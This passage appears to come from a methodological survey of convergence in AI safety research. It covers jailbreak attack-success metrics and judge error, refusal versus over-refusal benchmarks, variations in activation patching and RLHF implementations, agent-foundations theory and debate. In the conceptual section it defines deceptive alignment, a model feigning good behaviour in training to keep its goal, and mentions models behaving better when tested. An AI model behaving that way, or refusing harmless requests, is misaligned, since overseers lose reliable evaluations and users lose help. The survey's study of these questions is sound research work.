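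Even with the same unit and the same judge, rates may not be comparable, because a judge can make different errors on different models. If α is the true success rate, the rate that the judge reports will on average be:

reported rate = (share of real successes accepted) × α + (share of failures accepted) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each model's replies correctly. The judge reports a rate of 46 per cent for one model and 60 per cent for the other. These figures imply that it counts 76 per cent of real successes and 16 per cent of failures as successes for the first model, and 90 and 30 per cent for the second. The problem is worse for safer models. With a true rate of 5 per cent and the first model's error rates, the judge would report 19 per cent, and four in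 five of the reported successes would be false.

The choice of prompts also belongs on the list. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published set. They concluded that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one prompt, clearly not violate it for two, and be borderline for the other seven, so a model that answered all ten might have done little wrong.

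They recommend that researchers report the judge's performance separately for each model and each attack. In their literature review, they often found ambiguous definitions of attack success and code releases that left out the calculation. The test for nominal reuse would return many unknowns in such cases. But their argument rests on selected examples, so it can't show how many published comparisons fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) similarly objects that the critique is qualitative and does not measure how much evidence is lost.

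### Do benchmarks for the same concept agree?

Another way to check shared names is to run the benchmarks and see whether their results agree. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, did this with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped benchmarks under a shared concept when the creators described their purposes in similar ways. This gave four capability concepts, such as reasoning, covering 17 benchmarks, and seven safety concepts, such as refusal and bias, covering the other 39.

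They ran up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark, ranked the models by score, and calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair of rankings. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. They then excluded four benchmarks on which the leading models had nearly the same scores and four with unreliable answer formats, which left 48.

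| Comparison of average correlations | Result |
|---|---|
| Within capability concepts, minus within safety concepts | +0.29 |
| Capability benchmarks with the same concept, minus those with different concepts | 0.00 |
| Between refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) | −0.42 |
| Bias scores from the same benchmark for different groups, minus scores from different benchmarks for the same group | +0.72 |

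Benchmarks for the same capability usually ranked the models similarly, but those for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often did not, and many pairs of these had correlations near or below zero. In the last row, a benchmark's gender score agreed much better with its own race score than with another benchmark's gender score, which makes it especially hard to treat "gender bias" as one measurable thing.

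A second analysis found the same difference in individual answers. Desai and colleagues tested whether one ability score per model could predict its answers on two benchmarks as well as separate scores could. Separate scores improved predictions more for safety benchmarks that share a concept (by 0.032) than for capability benchmarks that do (by 0.012). Both gains were modest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction.

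They also conclude that a shared scoring format predicts agreement better than a shared concept. In a regression on benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. However, format and concept nearly coincide in these benchmarks, because language models judged all but one of the refusal scores and none of the reasoning or comprehension scores. This weakens the evidence, since the regression has little information to separate the two effects.

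Disagreement between benchmarks doesn't by itself establish nominal reuse. Desai and colleagues assigned the concepts themselves, and some are broad. Their "unsafe behavior" group includes a test of knowledge about dangerous weapons and a test of whether models flatter users, and the creators of these tests never claimed to measure the same thing. A concept such as bias may also have several legitimate dimensions. Agreement doesn't prove that benchmarks share a procedure either. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another, perhaps because generally capable models do well on both.

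The study also contains two useful tests of implementation. In the first, the team rescored four benchmarks with a different language model as judge. All nine main findings held, and the correlation between refusal and over-refusal moved only from −0.42 to −0.48.

The second test compared the team's rankings with published results from the HELM evaluation harness for 14 benchmarks and three models. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on the other four. HELM had shown the models worked examples before each question, while Desai and colleagues gave only instructions. On one of the four, they asked for one-word answers, although 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two words, and 47 of the models they tested scored zero on all 52. On several, they kept HELM's limit of 25 tokens (words or parts of words). This was too short for models that began with an explanation because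 they had seen no examples.

The contrast between 0.74 and 0.25 is partly a result of selection, because the team excluded those four benchmarks for disagreeing with HELM. A ranking of three models is also a very coarse measure. But the causes of the failures are clear. The comparison also showed that the two studies had used the same name for different models. On one benchmark, "Llama-2-7B" scored 85 per cent for HELM and 18 per cent for Desai and colleagues. HELM had tested the base model, and the newer study had tested the chat-tuned version.

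### Activation patching

In the earlier definition of activation patching, the replacement values come from a second input. According to *MIB*, the term also covers setting the values to zero or adding random noise. Barez and colleagues give a general formula for the importance of a set of components S on an input x:

importance = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S set to reference values)

M is a score, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. The formula leaves the reference values open.

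Suppose a component in GPT-2 Small outputs 5 whenever a sentence requires a name, plus 1 if the answer is the first name or minus 1 if it is the second. It therefore outputs 6 when the answer is the first name. The score M rises by one for each unit of output.

| Replacement | New value | Measured importance |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from a sentence with the other answer | 4 | 2 |
| Mean over both kinds of sentence | 5 | 1 |
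| Zero | 0 | 6 |

Resampled and mean values remove the information about which name is right but keep the signal that the sentence needs a name, while setting values to zero removes both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains a weakness of each method. Setting values to zero can put the model in a state it would never normally reach. Using a mean can do the same, since the average of points on a circle lies at the centre and not on the circle. Resampling avoids this problem but requires a suitable second input for every example.

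In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how much the choices that define a patching procedure matter. They identified six choices: the size of the components, whether to patch whole components or the connections between them, the replacement value, the word positions, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to patch the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all six choices the same way.

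In the published settings, the average pair of studies shared about two of the six choices. Where a study used different settings for finding circuits and for evaluating them, this count uses the evaluation settings. Three of the 21 pairs shared five choices, and four shared none. These figures may slightly overstate the agreement, because the last two choices always went together in these studies, so the count includes the same decision twice.

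Miller and colleagues then varied only how they tested the best-known circuit, the one for indirect object identification. The original researchers had found that the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full model's preference for the right name. Other combinations of reasonable testing choices gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero.

The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's preference for the right name is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 2 on the second. Averaging the preferences first gives a score of 100 per cent (2.5 divided by 2.5). Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent.

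A newer experiment shows that such changes can also be harmless. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits from five models on six tasks and measured how much accuracy fell. They first set the removed components to zero, then repeated the experiment with the components set to their mean values. For circuits made of attention heads and processing blocks, the drops in accuracy under the two methods correlated at 0.97, and the study's conclusions held.

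This result is compatible with the finding by Geng and colleagues, described earlier, that the replacement value can reverse which of two circuits looks better. Geng and colleagues replaced everything outside a circuit and compared close rivals, while Li and Subramani removed the circuit and checked whether performance suffered. Detecting a drop in performance is less demanding than ranking close rivals, so a cruder method may be enough.

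The choice of search method mattered much more in the same experiment. Li and Subramani used two fast methods for scoring components and built a circuit from each method's highest-scoring components. For the same task and model, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when the first method found both. A paper that reports "the circuit" for a task therefore needs to name the search method at least as much as the replacement value.

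Some researchers now state these choices as part of the result. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates each circuit together with a "patching setting" that specifies what to replace and where the new values come from. If this became normal practice, it would be much easier to detect when papers use the same name for different procedures.

### Training from human feedback

RLHF has similar problems. Researchers usually train a reward model on people's preferences, then adjust the language model to score well on it, often with an algorithm called PPO. A penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, can keep the model close to its starting point.

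Training labeled "PPO" may or may not include a KL penalty. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) describes the RLHF procedure as PPO with a KL penalty. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) treats PPO without one as standard and uses that version in its experiments.

When there is a penalty, researchers can estimate it in several ways. Suppose the trained model gives a word a probability of 0.5 and the original model gave it 0.25. The simplest estimate is the logarithm of their ratio, 0.69. The estimate used in the original version of GRPO, a newer algorithm, is 0.19. The two agree on average over many words sampled from the trained model, but they can push the model in different directions during training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) analyses the resulting biases. It also lists the different settings that three popular libraries need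 to include the simplest estimate in the reward as a penalty.

Papers can make opposite choices in how they implement GRPO and still use the same name. The algorithm generates several answers to the same prompt and rewards those that score better than the group's average. *RLAX* (2025) explains that the original version averages over the words in each answer and then over the answers. If one answer has 10 words and another has 90, each gets half the weight. A variant divides by a fixed maximum length instead, so the longer answer gets 90 per cent of the weight. Another difference is whether to calculate the loss by word or by whole answer, which *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) treats as an option within GRPO.

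The effect of such a choice may vary between models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compared three GRPO losses under identical conditions and found that the difference between the word-level and sentence-level versions depended on model size. An experiment on a small model therefore can't establish that the choice between them is harmless for a large one.

Weak implementations also make poor baselines. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) tried the PPO implementation from TRL, a widely available library, but found it sensitive to its settings and not competitive with other methods, and so used it in only one part of the experiments. A reader who sees "PPO" lose to a new method can't tell whether the algorithm is worse or that implementation needed more tuning.

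### When variation is harmless

These differences could all be ordinary adaptation of methods to new questions, a view Miller and colleagues largely accept. They suggest zero replacement for researchers who want to include the mechanism that recognises the need for a name, and mean replacement for those who want to study only the choice between names. Similarly, a success rate per prompt suits someone worried about a persistent attacker, while a rate per attempt better measures how often a single request succeeds.

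This is a good defence of the researchers' choices, but it doesn't justify counting them as the same choice. Two groups that adapt a method to answer different questions may both get sound results that still can't be compared. The defence also applies only to deliberate choices, which excludes a penalty that comes from a library's default settings.

Whether a variation is harmless depends on the conclusion being drawn. In Li and Subramani's experiment, circuits made of individual neurons were fairly specific to their task. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 points more than removing another task's circuit when they replaced the neurons' activations with zeros, and by 36.1 points more when they used means. Both results support the claim that these circuits are specific, but the variation matters for comparisons between papers, since another paper's figure of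 33 would be higher than the first result and lower than the second.

As a practical rule, a variation can be considered harmless for a given type of conclusion if experiments that change only that choice leave the conclusion the same across several models and tasks. A variation affects the result if it changes a ranking or moves a score by more than the difference a paper reports. Most variations have probably never been tested this way, and assuming they are harmless would be a mistake.

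### Discounting shared names

An index of convergence could start with pairs of papers that use the same name for a method or metric. It would count a pair as real reuse only if the papers agree on every choice known to affect the relevant kind of result. The seven patching studies show how much this rule matters.

| What counts as a match | Matching pairs (of 21) | Effective number of procedures |
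|---|---|---|
| Same broad name | 21 | 1 |
| Same type of replacement value (resampled or mean) | 15 | 1.3 |
| All six choices | 0 | 7 |

The first rule shows complete standardization, and the last shows none. The last is too strict if some of the six differences are harmless, but the first leaves out differences that can move a score from 87 per cent to below zero. Giving each pair partial credit for the share of choices in common would describe reasonably well how similarly researchers work, but it would be a poor guide to whether their results are comparable, because a single mismatch can reverse a finding.

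As with unnamed software, missing information should produce a range. Suppose ten papers report an attack success rate. Four count prompts, two count attempts and four don't specify the unit. Of the 45 possible pairs, seven definitely share a unit. If those last four papers also counted prompts, 29 pairs would share one. The index should therefore report that between 16 and 64 per cent of pairs share a unit.

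An index that only discounts shared names would be biased towards finding divergence. It should also record convergence where different names describe the same procedure, as with NESSiE's three scores or the several terms for activation patching.

Better reporting could also distort the trend. If papers begin to state their judges, replacement values and penalty settings, coders will find mismatches they couldn't see in earlier papers, and the field may appear to diverge even if its methods haven't changed. To avoid this, coders could recover missing settings from the older papers' code where possible, and compare years only on the choices that papers from both years report.

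## Agent foundations and conceptual work: evidence from definitions and proofs

Experiments are rare in agent foundations, so counts of software, models and benchmarks are near zero, but that doesn't mean the field is disorderly or immature. Number theory would also score near zero, yet number theorists agree on what a prime number is and nearly always on whether a proof is correct. Measuring convergence among alignment theorists requires counting what mathematicians share, which is mostly definitions, theorems and problems.

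### Five things to count

| Indicator | Counts as reuse | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Proving or computing something about the object as first defined | Describing it under "related work" |
| Theorem as a lemma | Using the theorem as a step in a new proof | Citing it as motivation |
| Formal setting | Asking a new question about the same objects under the same rules | Borrowing the vocabulary |
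| Named problem | Solving or narrowing the problem as first stated | Solving a different problem with the same name |
| Machine-checked library | Importing an earlier definition into code and using it | Writing in the same proof language |

A coder could also note whether the later paper kept the definition, generalized it or restricted it to a special case, and whether its authors had any tie to the original researchers.

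Research on programs that read each other's source code shows all five kinds of reuse. Its usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, defined a program called FairBot that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof about the other, because of Löb's theorem (1955). The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some sentence P, it can also prove P.

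FairBot may search for a proof forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) therefore proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and uses it to show that two FairBots with a large enough limit still cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell published a list of open problems about such programs in 2022. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solves the third problem on that list.

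The problem is to determine how two programs act when they play each other. DupocBot defects unless it finds a short proof that its opponent cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a short proof that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other. In the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues chose, the same swap turns any proof into another of equal length, so the two programs must play opposite actions. DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will too, so it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates.

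The solution holds for a proof system with this symmetry built in. The paper is still good evidence of cumulative work, because it settles several more of the 2022 problems and refutes one of the 2022 paper's examples, and none of its six authors had worked on the earlier papers. Some matchups remain undecided because they depend on an open question that logicians already study: how long a system's proof must be to show that the system has no contradictions up to a given length.

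Counting names would have missed part of this continuity, because Critch's length-limited FairBot and the later DupocBot follow the same rule.

### Counting reuse in proof libraries

Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which software checks every step of a proof. They started from *Foundation*, a library of mathematical logic that already contains Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and added ten basic definitions.

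Reuse can be counted exactly in code like this, because each theorem's dependencies are recorded. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 8.4 million dependencies among 308,129 definitions, theorems and other items in Lean's main mathematics library. It also gives two reasons for caution. Developers used a median of only 1.6 per cent of the material they imported, so an import is weak evidence of use. The best-connected items were often parts of the language's machinery rather than important mathematics.

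The size of a library is an even poorer measure of convergence. The program-game formalization has about 159,000 lines after two months of work, and AI models wrote most of them. Imports by other research groups would be better evidence that theorists had settled on its definitions.

### Logical induction and natural abstractions

Later researchers have built on some of the other lines of work in agent foundations much more than on others. **Logical induction**, introduced by Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, concerns uncertainty about mathematics. For example, someone may not know whether the trillionth digit of π is 7, even though the answer is already fixed. Levine (2026) explains the definition through a market in *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field. A logical inductor gives each mathematical sentence a price that changes daily as proofs arrive.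 The prices must be set so that no trader with limited losses and a reasonable amount of computing time can make unlimited profit.

The definition rules out an inductor that always prices "the next digit is 7" at 0.5. A trader could keep selling that bet, collecting 0.5 each time and paying out 1 about once in ten digits, for an average profit of 0.4 per bet.

Some later papers cite logical induction without reusing it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) describes logical inductors accurately and then explains why its own approach differs. A logical inductor gives more weight to methods that have predicted well so far, whereas a heuristic estimator is meant to base its estimates on arguments about the quantity being estimated. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) also cites logical induction, but the foundation named in its title is reflective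 oracles, which answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a similar construction and proves that an oracle exists whose answers match what a predictor relying on it would compute. In this small sample, theorists who study self-referential prediction seem to have found oracles easier to build on than logical inductors.

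The definition also varies. In one forum discussion, the traders had unlimited computing time. A theorem about one version may fail for another, so a coder would have to check which version each paper used.

**Natural abstractions** research studies when two minds will form concepts that translate into each other. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make identical predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable is a natural latent if the observations are independent once its value is known (mediation) and each observation alone determines its value (redundancy). The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent for two distant regions of it, because the temperature can be worked out from either region and nothing else connects them.

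Their main theorem is that Alice can be sure of expressing her variable in terms of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural. For example, suppose one observation consists of the season and a coin toss, and the other consists of the season and a separate coin toss. Alice explains the link between them by the season. Bob might use the season and the first coin toss, which also explain the link, but Alice can still recover the season from his variable. If Alice's variable had also included a coin toss, Bob could have left that toss out of his, and she could not have recovered her variable from it.

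The proof uses ordinary probability theory, so any probability theorist could check or extend it without learning specialized terminology. The theorem still holds approximately when its two conditions hold approximately. Levine, a mathematician from outside the original group, includes it in the survey alongside condensation, Eisenstat's different approach to the same question. This outside attention has not yet produced a new theorem.

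### Infra-Bayesianism and causal models of agents

Bayesian reasoning is most reliable when the reasoner's list of possible worlds includes the real one. No AI system can have such a list, because the real world contains the system itself and others at least as complex. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator set out in 2020, lets an agent hold a set of possible descriptions of the world without assigning them probabilities. The agent then judges each action by its worst expected result across that set.

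Suppose action A earns 10 in one possible world and 0 in another, while action B earns 4 in both. A Bayesian who considers the worlds equally likely chooses A, which earns 5 on average. An infra-Bayesian with no basis for those probabilities chooses B, because its worst case is better.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the fuller definition. Each description a has a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and a constant b, and values a payoff f as follows:

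a(f) = λ E_μ[f] + b

The agent uses the lowest value in its set. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds their expected payoff to b instead of discarding it, which keeps later choices consistent with earlier plans.

The paper is the first to build a working infra-Bayesian learning agent, though only for the special case of finitely many outcomes and a situation that doesn't change between decisions. The agent did better than ordinary ones in the worst case, as expected, since it was designed for that case. For measuring convergence, the paper is more useful as a warning that affiliations can overstate adoption. Its 15 authors list 14 institutions on at least three continents, which would look like wide adoption in a network study. But they worked on one project under one mentor in the training programme SPAR, so the paper should count as a single reuse.

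Infra-Bayesianism is also becoming easier for outsiders to use because Kosoy has restated some of its ideas in older terms. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis at the Hebrew University, Kosoy (2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. Kosoy describes the uncertainty with credal sets, sets of probability distributions that statisticians have used for decades, and proves limits on how much the agent loses by having to learn. Learning theorists can probably follow the thesis more easily than the forum posts, but its abstract doesn't contain the word "infra-Bayesian", so a search for that word would miss it.

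**Causal models of agents** have the clearest record of reuse among the four. A causal influence diagram shows which variables affect which others, and marks the agent's decisions and the outcomes it tries to optimize. Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all such diagrams meeting certain conditions, an agent that performs well under every change in a large family of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. More precisely, one can reconstruct the model from the agent's choices, and the error shrinks to zero as those choices approach the best possible.

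Levine illustrates the method with a choice between two medical treatments. Treatment A can work only if a hidden factor is present, and B only if it is absent. An experimenter raises the probability of the factor and finds that the agent switches from B to A at 40 per cent. At that point the treatments must look equally good to the agent, so 0.4 times A's success rate when the factor is present equals 0.6 times B's when it is absent. The agent therefore behaves as if the first rate is 1.5 times the second. Repeating this for other variables recovers the rest of the model.

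Richens and Everitt then worked with Abel to prove a companion theorem about agents that pursue goals with many steps. The extension mentioned earlier, to agents that act at random and see only part of their surroundings, came from another group. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion* lists it as the project of Santiago Cifuentes, a fellow at the research organisation Dovetail. Levine has also turned the first theorem into a numbered open problem about how many observed choices are enough when the experimenter can query the agent only a limited number of times.

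### Theory borrowed from computer science

The theory behind debate had a head start because it built on interactive proofs, a mature formalism from complexity theory. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier. In their 2018 proposal, Irving, Christiano and Amodei treated the debaters as provers and the judge as the verifier. They proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time.

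A board game shows why this is plausible. Working out whether the first player can force a win may require examining an astronomical number of games, but a judge with two perfect players can find out by watching them play once.

The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) removed that assumption and allowed human judgments to vary at random. They treat human judgment as an oracle, a black box that the computation can consult. Their main theorem for random judgments requires that small changes in the oracle's answers cause only limited changes in the final result.

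*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* checks that theorem's correctness in Lean. It leaves out the memory requirements, measures time only by the number of oracle queries, and uses a slightly different condition on the oracle that makes the theorem a little stronger. The code's description lists all of these differences, which are small. Papers on attack success rates or activation patching seldom offer anything comparable. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) noted that the basic setting was now in place for later results.

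The best evidence of convergence comes from critics of debate. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate needs two equally able AI systems, one of them honest, and proposes protocols with a single prover. Older single-prover results fail when the computation consults an oracle, so the paper proves new ones for two cases, when a small share of wrong answers can't change the result and when the oracle has a simple algebraic structure. It rejects debate but keeps the framework of provers, verifier and oracle, and the requirement that both sides' work be feasible, so researchers who disagree about debate can tell exactly which assumption they disagree on.

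Debate theorists have borrowed from complexity theory, the field that Shimi contrasted with alignment research. Their agreement on what counts as a result therefore predates alignment research, and much of it belongs in the baseline. But complexity theory can't show whether human judgment meets the conditions on the oracle. In a forum exchange about one proposed protocol, a debate researcher wrote that the protocol needed an assumption about which problems are similar, and that nobody on the team knew how to formalize that assumption usefully.

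### Shared terms and arguments in conceptual work

Conceptual researchers don't prove theorems, so the closest equivalents to definitions and lemmas in their work are terms and forms of argument. Both can be counted, but only after someone has checked what they mean.

"Deceptive alignment" is a good test case. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for a model that has a different goal from the one its developers intended, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that training won't change its goal. A coder could record which of these three conditions each paper requires. A model that falsely tells a user it has run a test is deceptive in the everyday sense but needn't meet any of them. Evidence that a model behaves better whenever it detects a test establishes at most part of the definition, unless it also shows why the model does so.

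Definitions of related terms already vary in this way. According to the catalogue of safety research described earlier, some work on detecting lies counts a statement as a lie only if the model intends to deceive, while other work requires only that the model believe the statement is false. Counting papers that mention deception would group these two definitions together.

Even "agent" has no single meaning. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a university working paper, uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal structure makes that process possible. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns only what an agent does, so it requires no particular internal structure. *A phylogeny of agents* describes how an economist, a biologist and a cognitive scientist could watch the same ant colony and each see a different kind of agency. These uses are all reasonable, but a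 claim such as "agents seek power" may be true under some of them and false under others.

A common form of argument starts from the consistency of preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. Competition or training should weed out such agents, so advanced AI systems will have consistent preferences. A classic theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that these systems will act as if they were maximizing the expected value of some quantity.

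Researchers can share this argument and still disagree about how much it proves. The trading story supports only one of the theorem's four conditions, that preferences don't run in circles. The theorem also requires, for example, that the agent can compare any two options. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a Lean proof of the theorem as a foundation for alignment, but few people doubted the theorem. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems will meet its conditions, and a Lean proof can't settle that. A useful count would therefore record the premises each paper accepts as well as the argument it uses.

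### How theorists describe their own field

Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* says that agent foundations has no agreed concepts, theories or methods, but does have a "generally agreed-upon cluster of phenomena and problems". It comes from a wiki whose only writer at the start was Alex Altair, according to Altair's *About this wiki*, so the claim is an informed opinion and not a survey result.

The second half of the statement may be too optimistic. Dovetail's *Our research agenda* says that the problems lack well-defined success criteria and that the task is to find definitions others will accept. Agreement on a problem is weak if nobody can tell when it is solved. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* gives an example, the conjecture that a system which behaves like an agent probably has the internal structure of one. Scott Garrabrant described it in 2019, John Wentworth offered a bounty for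 progress on a version of it, and Dovetail has its own version. All three share a name and an intuition, but a proof of one might not settle the others. The open problems about DupocBot and CupodBot are narrower, and outsiders could solve one because it was stated exactly.

Theorists accept the ordinary mathematical standard for a valid proof, which Dovetail's statement leaves out, but they disagree about whether a given theorem is really about agents. Altair (2025), who works in the field, writes in *Agent foundations* that the aim is to understand something in the real world, but the methods are almost entirely mathematical, and researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study. Altair sees no use for experiments in this work, because AI models don't yet display the phenomenon being studied.

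A critic replied to the essay that mathematicians produce many elegant structures that never describe anything real, and that only observation can show which few do. The critic asked why anyone should trust a theory of agents about future AI models if it explains nothing about people or current models. Another commenter answered that Turing machines and information theory came largely from mathematical and philosophical thinking, and that most experiments also produce nothing useful. Both points are fair, but the critic's question still needs an answer, because without some test of relevance, theorists could agree completely on a definition and still be wrong about what it describes.

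### Fragmentation or useful rivalry

There is plenty of evidence for the view that the field is fragmented. *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* lists ten approaches to the foundations of intelligent systems, eight of which are labelled with the name of a person or organisation. BlueDot's *Unit 7*, part of a course for newcomers, assigns separate readings on logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and a third framework. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* considers five existing models of an agent, rejects them all and proposes a sixth.

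Some of this variety is harmless because the frameworks answer different questions. Logical induction is about unproved mathematics, natural latents are about shared concepts, and infra-Bayesianism is about worlds too complex to model. A field can need all three, just as safety evaluators need separate tests for malicious users and malicious web pages. Variety is better called fragmentation when two frameworks address the same question and nobody compares them.

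Researchers usually defend rival formalisms by arguing that young theories need them, because nobody can know in advance which definition will prove fruitful. Altair's comparison of agent foundations with the theory of computation supports this defence well. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined "computable" in very different ways, and Turing then proved the definitions equivalent. The agreement between rival definitions made mathematicians more confident that they had found the right concept. But the critic of Altair's essay suspects that computation was unusually easy to formalize, and one success can't show that agency will be similar.

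The history suggests looking for theorems that connect one formalism with another, and a few exist. Aryal and colleagues show that their infra-Bayesian agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian one when it has only one description of the world. Duclaux and colleagues extend program games to players who know only part of each other's code, and recover both the original theory and ordinary game theory as extreme cases.

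Levine compares two accounts of agency, one in which an agent maximizes a utility function and another, from neuroscience, in which it acts to make its observations match a preferred distribution. If the utility is the logarithm of the preferred probability, the accounts differ only in whether information has value of its own, because the second includes an extra term that rewards the agent for gaining it.

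These links mostly connect alignment theories to older theories outside the field. Links between rival theories within alignment are harder to find. For example, Levine presents natural latents and condensation side by side but gives no theorem for when a concept found by one would also be found by the other.
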